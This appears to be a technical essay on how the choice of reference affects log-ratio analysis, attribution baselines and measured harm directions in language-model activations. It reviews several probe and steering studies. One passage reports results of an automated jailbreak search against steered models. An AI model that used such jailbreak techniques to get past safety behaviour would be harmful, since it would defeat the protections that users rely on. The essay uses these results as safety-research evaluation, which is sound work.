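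As in multinomial regression, some results are the same for every denominator. Greenacre (2021), in *Compositional data analysis*, predicts what 30 European countries spend on housing from the shares of four other budget items. Dividing by education instead of health replaces education's coefficient of −0.904 with one of −0.157 for health. The coefficients for defence and the economy stay at 0.029 and 1.032, and the model still explains 29.5 percent of the variance. Because the shares are predictors, the item in the denominator has an implied coefficient equal to minus the sum of the others. In multinomial regression, the reference is one of the outcome categories, and changing it shifts all the coefficients.

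### Correlation from a common denominator

In 1897 Karl Pearson described a problem with ratios that he called spurious correlation. If three quantities x, y and z are unrelated, the ratios x/z and y/z will still be correlated across many random triplets, because a small z makes both ratios large and a large z makes both small. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of three bones of the skeleton. If one groups the measurements in threes at random and divides two by the third, the ratios will still have a correlation "probably approaching" 0.5.

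With logarithms, the reason for that number is easy to see. Let ln x and ln y each have variance v, and let ln z have variance w, all independent. Then ln(x/z) and ln(y/z) each have variance v + w, and their covariance is w, since z is all they have in common. Hence

correlation = w / (v + w)

This correlation is 0.5 when the denominator varies as much as the numerators, 0.8 when its variance is four times theirs, and 0.1 when its variance is a ninth of theirs. The same formula gives the cosine between the directions for unrelated harm categories measured from one random anchor.

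"Spurious" is a slightly unfair name, because the correlation between the ratios is real and someone who cares about the ratios themselves should treat it as real. However, it is a mistake to infer from it that x and y are related.

### Choosing a stable reference part

If a shared denominator creates correlation in proportion to how much it varies, a good denominator varies little. *The chiPower transformation* (Greenacre, 2022) gives a second reason to choose a reference with little variation. When ln x_ref is nearly constant, ln(xᵢ/x_ref) is close to ln xᵢ minus a constant, so one can interpret it as a statement about part i. Greenacre also accepts choosing the reference by subject knowledge, or by a statistical test of how well the resulting distances between samples match those from all the pairwise ratios.

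No reference is best for every purpose, so subject knowledge matters when choosing one. In *GeoCoDA*, Grunsky, Greenacre and Kjarsgaard (2023) analyse 22 chemical elements in kimberlite rock. Any of the 22 could be the denominator, and they recommend choosing on both statistical and geochemical grounds, since the choice can reveal trends that they might otherwise miss.

Tang and colleagues pass on a longer list of criteria from research on microbes. The reference should be interpretable, abundant, stable, present in nearly every sample, and the same across the groups being compared. Because the reference is the denominator of every ratio, all the ratios will tend to differ between sick and healthy people if the reference does. They also warn that outliers in the reference distort all the ratios.

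Wang (2022) proves in *Robust Differential Abundance Test in Compositional Data* that the data may not show which parts are stable. Wang defines a reference set as a group of parts whose shares all change by the same factor between two conditions. Suppose four equal shares of 0.25 become (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The first two parts form a valid reference set, and so do the last two. The last two fell to a quarter of their former level relative to the first two, but the first two quadrupled relative to the last two. Wang shows that such contradictions can arise when reference sets contain half the parts or fewer, and that they disappear if one assumes a set with more than half.

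The majority rule makes the question well defined, but it is an assumption about the world. Wang notes that compositional data alone cannot show that the actual amounts in the reference set stayed constant. Likewise, the category means alone cannot show whether a component shared by harm directions comes from the harms or from the safe set.

### What centring costs

The centred log-ratio treats all parts alike, so it needs no reference part. One drawback is that the D centred values always add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the rest. Their covariance matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, and many standard methods need one. Greenacre recommends a generalized inverse, a substitute that exists even for singular matrices. The isometric log-ratio solves the problem by using D − 1 coordinates, but each usually mixes several parts and is harder to interpret.

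The second drawback is that a centred value depends on which parts the researcher included. Greenacre's tables give Belgium's spending for 2019 twice, once with four budget items and once with ten. Health is 1.14 times as large as economic affairs in both. The centred log-ratio of health, calculated from the percentages in the tables, is 0.65 among the four items and 0.99 among the ten, because the longer list adds small items that lower the geometric mean. Greenacre therefore advises against using centred values to represent individual parts and treats them as a convenient way to compute differences between parts.

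Subtracting the grand mean from harm categories has the same two costs.

### Sampling error from a shared reference

In practice, researchers estimate the reference from a finite sample, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. All the contrasts computed from that sample share the same estimation error.

Suppose each harm category has n prompts, the reference has n₀, and a given coordinate of the activations has variance σ² within every group. The estimated contrast for fraud is the fraud average minus the reference average, so its sampling variance is σ²/n + σ²/n₀. The contrast for violence has the same variance. The two share only the reference average, so the covariance of their errors is σ²/n₀. Dividing gives

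correlation of the errors = (1/n₀) / (1/n + 1/n₀) = n / (n + n₀)

With equal group sizes, this is 0.5. With 1,000 prompts per category and 10 in the reference, it is 1000/1010, or about 0.99, so nearly all the error in every contrast comes from the same 10 prompts.

A correlation of 0.99 between errors doesn't mean that the estimated vectors have a cosine of 0.99. That depends on how large the errors are compared with the true differences. Let T be the variance of a single prompt's activation, summed over all coordinates, and suppose that two harm vectors are truly perpendicular, each with squared length T/10. If the variation is spread over many directions, the expected cosine is roughly

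(T/n₀) / (T/10 + T/n + T/n₀)

With n = 1,000 and n₀ = 10, the cosine is 0.50. With 1,000 reference prompts, it is 0.01. If there are only 10 reference prompts and the categories don't differ from the reference at all, the first term in the denominator is zero and the cosine is 0.99. Someone could therefore label two random batches of harmless prompts "fraud" and "violence", subtract the average of 10 more harmless prompts from each batch's average, and get two nearly parallel "harm directions".

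A reference of 10 prompts is plausible, since Shah and colleagues used one that small. However, they trained probes, and the formula doesn't directly apply to those.

Sampling error is easy to reduce. For a fixed total number of prompts and K harm categories, the variance of each contrast is smallest when the reference is √K times as large as each category. For 55 categories, that ratio is about 7.4, and the correlation between errors drops to 0.12. A researcher can also divide the reference prompts at random and use a separate portion for each category. The errors are then independent, so any similarity that remains in expectation comes from the true means. Comparing the cosines from shared and separate portions of the same size shows how much the sharing contributed to the similarity. Neither enlarging nor dividing the reference set removes a real peculiarity of the safe prompts, because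 every portion has it.

Comparing two harms directly avoids the problem, because the reference average cancels and leaves a variance of 2σ²/n. With n = 1,000 prompts per harm category, the variance is 0.002σ², compared with 0.101σ² for the contrast between either harm and the 10-prompt reference.

### Which results apply to activations

Log-ratios don't apply to activations, because activations aren't proportions. Coenders and Arimany Serrat (2026), in *Accounting statement analysis at industry level*, note that a ratio is meaningful only for quantities with a true zero and no negative values. A coordinate of an activation can be negative, and a value of zero doesn't mean something is absent. Activations also have no fixed total, so the mean activation for fraud can change without forcing the mean for violence to change.

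The linear algebra does apply, because taking logs turns a ratio into a subtraction, ln xᵢ − ln x_ref, which has the same form as hᵢ − s. A part of the composition corresponds to a harm category, and a sample corresponds to a coordinate, so each part has one log per sample just as each category has one number per coordinate. The correlation between two log-ratios across samples then corresponds to the cosine between two harm vectors, except that the correlation also subtracts each log-ratio's average across samples.

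Distances between samples change with the additive reference. In the example with three shares, the move has length 1.30 with the first part as the denominator and 0.80 with the second. Distances between harm categories don't depend on the anchor, because categories correspond to parts, and the distance between two parts' lists is the same for every denominator.

Most of the advice on choosing a reference part carries over to choosing a safe set. A stable reference corresponds to a safe set whose mean activation changes little from one sample to the next. A reference that doesn't differ between groups corresponds to a safe set that doesn't resemble some harms more than others. The advice about abundance and zeros doesn't carry over, because it is meant to keep the logarithms usable.

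*Partial Correlations in Compositional Data Analysis* (Erb, 2019) shows that the correlation between two log-ratios no longer depends on the reference once one adjusts for all the other parts, including the reference itself, so any of those parts can serve as the denominator. The same adjustment may be useful for harm vectors. One would remove from the fraud and theft vectors whatever the remaining category vectors can reproduce, then take the cosine of what is left. Using the violence mean instead of the safe mean as the anchor would not change the result, provided that both are in the adjustment.

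For K mutually perpendicular categories, each at distance r from a common point that lies at distance D from the anchor, this partial cosine is

D² / (r² + (K − 1)D²)

With 55 categories and D = 3r, the ordinary cosine is 0.90 and the partial cosine is 0.02. But adding or dropping a category can still change the result, and so can bringing in a safe set from outside the adjustment. Like centring, the adjustment also removes almost everything the harms have in common.

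## Baselines in attribution methods

An attribution method explains one output of a model by dividing it among the parts of the input, for example by scoring how much each pixel contributed to the label "dog". Most of these methods compare the input with a reference input called the baseline. Researchers have disagreed for years about how to choose the baseline, and their arguments bear on the choice of a safe set for a harm direction.

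### Integrated gradients

The best-known method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The paper defines an attribution as a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of input xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a baseline x′. It justifies using a baseline on the grounds that when people blame something for an outcome, they imagine what would have happened without it.

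A simpler approach would use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. But gradients mislead when the output levels off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

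IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor is how far the feature moves between them, and the integral is the average gradient along the line connecting them. Usually, 20 to 300 points on the line are enough to approximate the integral.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

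Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

To see why, let g(α) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of the gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating each term from 0 to 1 gives that input's attribution, so the attributions sum to the integral of g′, which is g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′).

The function F = 2x₁ + 3x₂ has an output of 5 at the input (1, 1). Its gradients are 2 and 3 everywhere, so the attributions relative to a baseline (x′₁, x′₂) are 2(1 − x′₁) and 3(1 − x′₂).

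| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (1.5, −1) | 0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |

All four rows satisfy completeness. The second input contributes +3 when the baseline sets it to 0 and −3 when the baseline sets it to 2, although the model and the input are the same. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution without a baseline is an ill-defined task even for very simple models, so the complexity of neural networks is not the cause.

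### The search for a baseline without signal

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline where the model's output is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly F(x), so a reader can treat them as a division of the output itself. This condition isn't enough to determine the division. In the table, the baselines (0, 0) and (1.5, −1) both give an output of zero but divide the 5 very differently.

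"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that the network scores near zero and that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". A low score is not enough because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photo of a microscope so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that photo would partly reflect the alteration. The paper suggests a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. No real text produces those zeros, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance.

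A black image may not be free of signal. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero, and so is the attribution. In a photo of a black cat on snow, the blackest pixels would get no attribution, however much the network relied on them. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection, that black pixels are themselves features. They add that the line from a black image to a photo starts far from anything in the training data, where the network's gradients mean little.

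Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, described the reference point as a hyperparameter that the researcher must choose, and showed that a harmless change to the input encoding could alter its meaning. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network with identical predictions by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

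A baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the dataset passed the uniform-shift test because it shifted with the data. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern added to every image, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. The average image would pass both tests, because any pattern added to every image is also added to their average. A safe-set mean is protected in the same way. However, a reference that shifts with the data can still be far from neutral.

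### Averaging over baselines

If any single baseline is somewhat arbitrary, one response is to use many. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, draws baselines at random from the training data and averages the resulting attributions. These averaged attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the data.

For a linear model, averaging attributions over several baselines gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines. Averaging the first three rows of the table gives attributions of 1.33 and 1, as does the single baseline (1/3, 2/3). Averaging prevents one odd example from determining the result, but the attributions are still relative to the chosen baselines. For example, the attributions for a photo of a dog describe how it differs from other dog photos if the baselines are all dog photos, and how it differs from photos in general if the baselines are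 photos of everything.

Some fields have a natural set of baselines. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. Physicists want to know what distinguishes a signal from the background, so background events are the relevant comparison.

Martino and Tschiatschek define "no information" by the network's output instead of its input, so they don't have to decide what an empty image looks like. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, and their method gradually changes the image so that the network's prediction approaches it. But the uniform prediction is only one possible reference. They note that the reference could instead favour one chosen class, to contrast the network's prediction with a specific alternative.

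### Baselines and Shapley values

Another group of methods uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which they could join the game. For a model, the players are the inputs, and someone has to decide what value each input takes before it joins.

When computing Shapley values, the simplest choice is to give an absent input its baseline value. Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same total differently between the inputs. Suppose F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the output rises only when the second input changes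 from its baseline value, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

Alternatively, one can fill in the missing inputs from data. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, both average zero, and the model computes F = x₁. At the input (1, 1), there are two reasonable ways to treat x₁ as missing:

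- Draw it from the data without regard to x₂. The draws average zero whether or not x₂ is known, so x₂ adds nothing, and x₁ gets all the credit.
- Draw it from the examples that match the known value of x₂. Knowing x₂ then reveals x₁, and each input gets half the credit.

The first definition credits only the features the model uses, while the second also credits features that reliably occur with them. Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan and Najmi catalogued four definitions of the Shapley value for explaining models, and that these definitions give different results even on simple examples.

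### How much the baseline matters in practice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photos using the image classifier ResNet18. To score each method, they ranked pixels by attribution and measured the network's confidence as they inserted or deleted pixels in that order. A good ranking makes confidence rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

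| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided version replaces the straight line with a path that starts by changing the pixels whose gradients are small. Kim and colleagues introduced the spectral version, which adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

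Switching from a zero baseline to a blurred copy of the photo nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients and cuts the spectral version's lead over it from 0.189 to 0.010. With the mean baseline, the guided version ranks first. Kim and colleagues used a black image for ordinary integrated gradients in their main comparison, so much of the ordinary method's deficit on this network comes from the baseline.

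The table doesn't establish that blurring is best, because each method has a different best baseline and the results cover only one network. The scoring also depends on a reference, as Sarpong and Commey point out about insertion and deletion tests in general. The researcher must choose what the image looks like before insertion and what replaces a deleted pixel. If that replacement is a blur, attributions measured from a blurred baseline may have an advantage.

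Changing the baseline can also change the sign of an attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found, according to Sarpong and Commey, that zero and mean baselines can give opposite signs for most features of the same input. In a linear model, this could happen because the sign flips for every feature whose value lies between the two baselines. If the baselines are a black image and an average image, those features include every pixel darker than average but not black.

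### Rules for choosing and reporting a baseline

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose that the baseline for a two-class classifier should be a point to which the network assigns equal probability for both classes, that lies within the range of the data, and that is as close as possible to the input. To find candidates, their algorithm starts from an example and moves it toward random members of whichever class currently has the lower predicted probability, taking smaller steps as the probabilities approach 50 percent.

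The rule avoids unrealistic baselines and paths that cross between classes several times. But it can make the sign of an attribution uninformative, as it does in a linear model. There, the nearest neutral point lies along the gradient, so for an input in the target class, each feature's displacement has the same sign as its gradient. Their product, the attribution, is therefore always positive or zero. Morasso and colleagues accordingly recommend examining the displacement and the accumulated gradient separately. They tested the rule only on synthetic data, the most complex being simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative.

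This rule also gives each input its own baseline, which helps explain what would have changed a particular decision but makes attributions harder to compare between inputs.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, without choosing a best baseline. Under the third item, a study should identify its baseline or, if it averages over several, give their distribution and the number of samples. Other items cover the output under study, the definition of a missing feature, the path and the known ways the method can fail. A reader could then at least tell whether two conflicting heatmaps came from the same comparison.

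### The baseline as part of the question

The checklist reflects the view that dependence on the baseline is not a defect. On this view, asking why a network gave a certain output always means asking why it gave that output rather than another, and the baseline provides the comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that predicts the global average temperature from a map of the year's temperatures.

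With a baseline of zeros, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and midlatitude oceans stand out. With the map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and they are small everywhere. A climate scientist could want any of these explanations, and it makes no sense to ask which is the true one.

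Higgs and colleagues support this view with an experiment on Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system with three variables and known equations. They trained a network to forecast the system and used the equations to calculate the attributions that three families of explanation methods should produce: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and methods with an explicit baseline. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation for the same family (excluding one variant), but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the calculation for a different family. So methods can disagree because they measure different quantities, even when each measures its own quantity well.

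An attribution method still has a baseline when the researcher doesn't state one. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input approximately compares that input with an input of all zeros. If the researcher first standardizes the inputs, zero becomes the mean, so this routine preprocessing step changes the comparison to one with the average input.

For Sarpong and Commey, dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers don't state which baseline they used or when they present the result as canonical. Otherwise it is "the correct behaviour".

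It seems right that attributions depend on the baseline. In the linear example, x₂'s contribution changes with the baseline, so a method that always gave the same number would obscure the choice of baseline. But declaring a baseline doesn't make the comparison useful. For example, few people want to know what distinguishes a photo from a black image. The declaration also has to describe the baseline's content, since "zero" meant black in one of Kindermans and colleagues' networks and white in the other.

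### The analogy with harm directions

Attributions and harm directions both describe a difference from a reference, so both leave out features shared with that reference. Those features may still matter to the model. A black cat's pixels may get zero attribution when the baseline is a black image, even if the model uses them to recognize the cat. Similarly, rudeness could be absent from a harm direction because the safe prompts were equally rude, even if the model uses rudeness as a sign of harm.

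The reporting advice also applies to harm directions. A study should name the dataset and give the number of prompts, because "harmless prompts" is as vague as "zero baseline".

But the two calculations have different structures. Integrated gradients divides one number among inputs known in advance, and researchers can use completeness to check the arithmetic. A harm direction is the difference between two group averages, and the components that matter, such as intent, topic and phrasing, are not separate coordinates. Many different splits into "intent" and "topic" add up to the same vector, so researchers can't tell from the sum which split is right.

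Computing a harm direction by subtracting averages also requires no path between the baseline and the input. The concern about unrealistic images along that path doesn't apply, because the model never has to process the safe average. Steering does raise a similar concern, because it pushes activations to values that ordinary text might not produce.

The biggest difference is that declaring the reference is a weaker defence for a harm direction than for an attribution. An attribution explains one prediction, and its baseline can appear beside it. Researchers reuse a harm direction in settings where the original comparison may no longer be relevant. The classifiers that flagged most of the harmless "How to make a bread" rewrites had declared their safe sets, Alpaca or Dolly, which made the error easier to diagnose but did not prevent it.

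One analysis can also use both kinds of reference. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) combined integrated gradients with concept activation vectors in *Best of both worlds*. Concept activation vectors are the directions of linear probes that separate examples of a concept from random examples. The random examples are the reference for the direction, and integrated gradients needs a separate baseline.

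They tested the combination on a network that identified whether a bar was horizontal or vertical. The bar's colour was irrelevant to the task, but the network's activations still encoded it. The standard gradient-based concept test found that colour had a significant influence in two of the three layers, but the combined method, with a black image as the baseline, did not.

Schrouff and colleagues also tried baselines made by removing some or all of the concept from the activation. For a harm direction v, the baseline would be h − λv, where h is the activation on a harmful request and λ sets how much of v is removed. The attribution would be the resulting change in, say, the probability of refusal. Like steering, this would test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not which part of the direction is responsible.

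## Whether harm is one direction or many

Two studies measured several categories of harm against Alpaca prompts. Shah and colleagues concluded that 55 kinds of harm lie almost along a single direction, and Maruyama and Pace concluded that seven kinds lie in a shared space but not along one direction. Both conclusions could describe the same geometry, because a dominant direction mostly reflects what the categories share, while the angles between the categories' directions also reflect how they differ. The choice of Alpaca as the reference class affects both measurements.

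### Fifty-five probes

Shah and colleagues took harmful questions from CatQA, a dataset that divides harm into 11 categories with five subcategories each. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe on 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at every token, taken from the attention output instead of the residual stream. They repeated most of the work on a Qwen model of similar size.

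The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on held-out data from the same sources. This is weak evidence of generalization because the test set was only a tenth of the data. With 20 prompts per probe, the test set was either two whole prompts or tokens from prompts that may also have appeared in training.

For a harder test, Shah and colleagues combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores. They tested this combined score on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Average accuracy fell to 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

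In most layers the probes didn't flag the maths problems, which we might expect them to do if they had learned only to detect prompts unlike Alpaca's. They also missed HarmBench prompts, especially in the early and late layers. So the probes responded to something that CatQA's questions have and maths problems lack, but what they learned carried over poorly to harmful prompts from another source.

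### What 95 percent on one direction implies

In the uncentred singular value decomposition of the 55 weight vectors, only the second-to-last layer needed more than one component to reach 95 percent of the energy. The Qwen model showed a similar pattern at lower energy thresholds. Shah and colleagues call the harmfulness subspace "low-rank linear".

A 95 percent share corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.95 under the formula for perpendicular categories. A cosine that high could come from a safe set that is far from the harms, or from harms that are very similar to each other.

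A cosine near 0.95 probably requires a systematic difference between CatQA's prompts and Alpaca's, which could be harm, subject matter, phrasing or all three. With 10 prompts on each side, sampling error in the Alpaca prompts can raise the expected cosine of unrelated differences in means only to about 0.5.

Probe weights aren't differences in means, so these numbers are only a guide. For ideal probes, replacing the safe mean s with s′ would still add the same vector, Σ⁻¹(s − s′), to all the weights. Real probes depart from this because the covariance Σ differs between categories and because training for a fixed number of steps leaves some trace of the starting weights. If all 55 probes started from the same weights, that trace would add another shared component, unrelated to harm or to Alpaca.

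The taxonomy gives a reason to doubt that the shared component represents an intention to hurt someone. Five of the 55 subcategories listed in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) are kinds of financial advice, such as retirement planning and debt management. The paper's example of a harmful prompt in this category is a request for a plan to put a person's whole savings into one meme stock.

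If the 55 weight vectors have equal lengths, the 5 percent of energy outside the dominant direction equals the total energy of 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 vectors. Even if the five financial probes accounted for all of it, their average squared cosine with the dominant direction would still be (5 − 2.75)/5 = 0.45. The probes for retirement planning and racial hate would therefore have a good deal in common. Both may detect questions that an AI company might not want its model to answer, or only a style of question that doesn't appear in Alpaca.

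The words that score highest on the probes don't show whether harm is one direction or many. Shah and colleagues ranked words from 300 passages of web text. Nine of the top ten words for weapons at layer 16 are also in the top ten for data theft at layer 19, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which look more like news reporting than harm. But the top ten for racial hate at layer 19 shares no words with the list for data theft.

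### Removing the first direction and training again

If a subcategory of harm occupied only one direction, removing that direction should make harmful and safe prompts hard to separate. Shah and colleagues tested this by projecting each probe's weight vector out of the activations and training a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90 to 87 percent. They suggest that each subcategory may have a more complex, nonlinear representation.

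A simpler possible explanation is that a probe's weight vector w usually isn't parallel to the difference in means d. If the angle between them is θ, projecting out w leaves a difference in means of length |d| sin θ. At 60°, 87 percent of the original length remains, so a new probe can use what is left of the same contrast.

Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means itself, which makes the two averages coincide on the fitting data, and got a very different result. He measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In four small chat models, it fell from close to 1 to an average of 0.60 when he read the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt, and to 0.78 when he read the final template token. The two studies differ in models, data and extraction, so the gap between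 their results may have other causes. Still, it suggests that successful classification after removing a probe's weights is poor evidence for a second harm direction.

The retrained probes also had a dominant component, with at least 84 percent of the energy in every layer. By the same formula, 84 percent corresponds to an average cosine of 0.84 and an anchor 2.3 times as far from the middle of the categories as the categories themselves are. Shah and colleagues interpret this component as a second shared direction, perpendicular to the first. But if the first probes were nearly parallel and each new probe uses what remains of the contrast with Alpaca, the remainders will also be similar.

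### Steering and clustering with the 55 vectors

Steering against the dominant direction made Llama safer. On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the share of safe responses rose from 89 to 100 percent at the best setting, while performance on general exam questions fell slightly. The success rate of an automated jailbreak search fell from 94 to 50 percent. In Qwen, the same search succeeded every time with or without steering.

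These results show that the direction can affect behaviour, at least in Llama, but not that harm is one-dimensional. A top component this strong is close to the average of the 55 vectors, so a single vector computed from all the harmful prompts together might have worked equally well.

Shah and colleagues also compared projecting out the dominant direction with projecting out all 55, and regard the similar outcomes as support for low rank. Each intervention raised the share of safe responses from 89 to 91 percent. That is a gain of two prompts out of 100, so the outcomes may be similar because neither intervention did much.

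Their clustering result is harder to attribute to the anchor, since for differences in means, the choice of safe set doesn't affect clusters based on distance. They clustered the weight vectors by distance and compared the clusters with CatQA's broad categories, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The index averaged 0.0003 over layers, and its highest value was 0.07.

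The model may not group these harms as CatQA does, but it seems quite likely that 10 prompts per subcategory are too few to tell. With 10 prompts, the error variance of the difference between two category means is 100 times what it would be with 1,000. Park and colleagues computed harm vectors from matched pairs on the same taxonomy and found that the effects of the vectors' category-specific parts ranked similarly across three models. This would be surprising if the categories didn't differ in a consistent way.

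### Seven categories during the training of Olmo

Maruyama and Pace ran 1,000 prompts from each of seven BeaverTails categories through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they took each category's average activation at layer 15 and subtracted the average for a fixed set of Alpaca prompts. The later version of the post, which they wrote with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, describes the work as an exploratory report.

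The directions for drug and weapons offences, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster by cosine similarity. Hate speech and discrimination lay further out, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. This arrangement was partly visible in the untrained network, changed most between initialization and step 100,000, and then stayed broadly stable. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to respond to instructions, moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general harm direction.

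An untrained network has no concept of privacy or violence, so the early arrangement must come from the text, from the fixed random network that processes it, or from the common reference. The classification scores at initialization show how well differences in the text alone can separate harmful from harmless prompts. AUROC was near its ceiling for every category when the test prompts came from BeaverTails and Alpaca. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the scores at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, but violence and privacy still scored near the ceiling even in the untrained network. The untrained network scored near chance only when the harmful and harmless prompts were closely matched.

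Privacy prompts therefore have some surface feature that separates them from Alpaca and survives rewording. This could be part of why privacy is an outlier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because violence prompts have such a feature too and violence is inside the tight cluster.

### What Alpaca could have done to the Olmo angles

The Olmo directions are raw differences in means, so at each checkpoint a new safe set would shift all seven by the same vector. That shift can change the cosines between the directions but not the distances between them, so an outlier by cosine is not necessarily an outlier by distance.

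Suppose three categories have these means, with invented numbers:

privacy (1, 2, 0, 0), violence (1, 0, 2, 0), financial crime (1, 0, 0, 2)

Every pair is the same distance apart, 2.83.

| Anchor | Privacy–violence cosine | Privacy–financial crime cosine | Violence–financial crime cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The second anchor shares some features specific to privacy. This overlap is enough to make privacy look unrelated to the other two harms, which now look related to each other. Something like this could happen if privacy prompts resemble ordinary requests for information more than the other harmful prompts do. It is not yet known whether Alpaca has this effect on Olmo's privacy direction, but the distances between the category means would help answer this question.

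The stability of the pattern doesn't rule out an anchor effect. Maruyama and Pace used the same Alpaca prompts at every checkpoint, so a bias from those prompts could persist throughout training. The shift at fine-tuning could also come partly from the reference, because Alpaca consists of instructions and fine-tuning changes how the model handles them. If fine-tuning moved the Alpaca average further from all the harmful averages, all the cosines would tend to rise, and the categories that started lowest would have the most room to rise.

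Maruyama and Pace also found that the seven directions changed at nearly the same points in training. A large shared component alone would produce this, since each direction would be mostly the same vector. But the category averages also moved together when measured without subtracting Alpaca, so the shared timing is real. The Alpaca average moved at the same points too, which suggests that the timing is a property of training in general and not of harm.

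Olmo's activations distinguish the seven categories of harmful prompts, and this finding doesn't depend on the choice of anchor. If all seven category means coincided, the seven directions would be identical for every safe set. They weren't identical, and with 1,000 prompts per category, sampling error is unlikely to explain stable differences. This result doesn't show how much of the distinction reflects the type of harm rather than its topic and vocabulary.

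A component that holds 95 percent of the energy leaves 5 percent in which categories can differ consistently. Shah and colleagues' finding that one shared component is much larger than the rest is therefore compatible with Maruyama and Pace's finding that the categories have structure.

### Other studies that count directions

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, and that safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. These findings are compatible if safety refusals have much in common and other refusals have less. But "consistent" and "distinct" both describe cosines between directions, which also depend on how far the refused prompts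 lie from the answered ones.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested for what they call a shared-anchor artifact. They trained one classifier to separate harmful requests from neutral questions, and another to separate questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt, from the same neutral questions. The two weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.25. A third classifier, trained without neutral questions, separated harmful requests from questions about the model perfectly in cross-validation, and it scored the neutral questions about halfway between the two.

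Khindkar and Povarova conclude that this rules out the artifact. It does show that the two kinds of prompt differ, a difference that a shared anchor can neither create nor hide, but not how much the neutral questions contributed to the 0.25. Still, a shared anchor is a weak objection to a claim that vectors are different, because it typically makes them look more similar. The study had only 10 prompts of each kind for fitting, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and they say that the classifiers are underdetermined.

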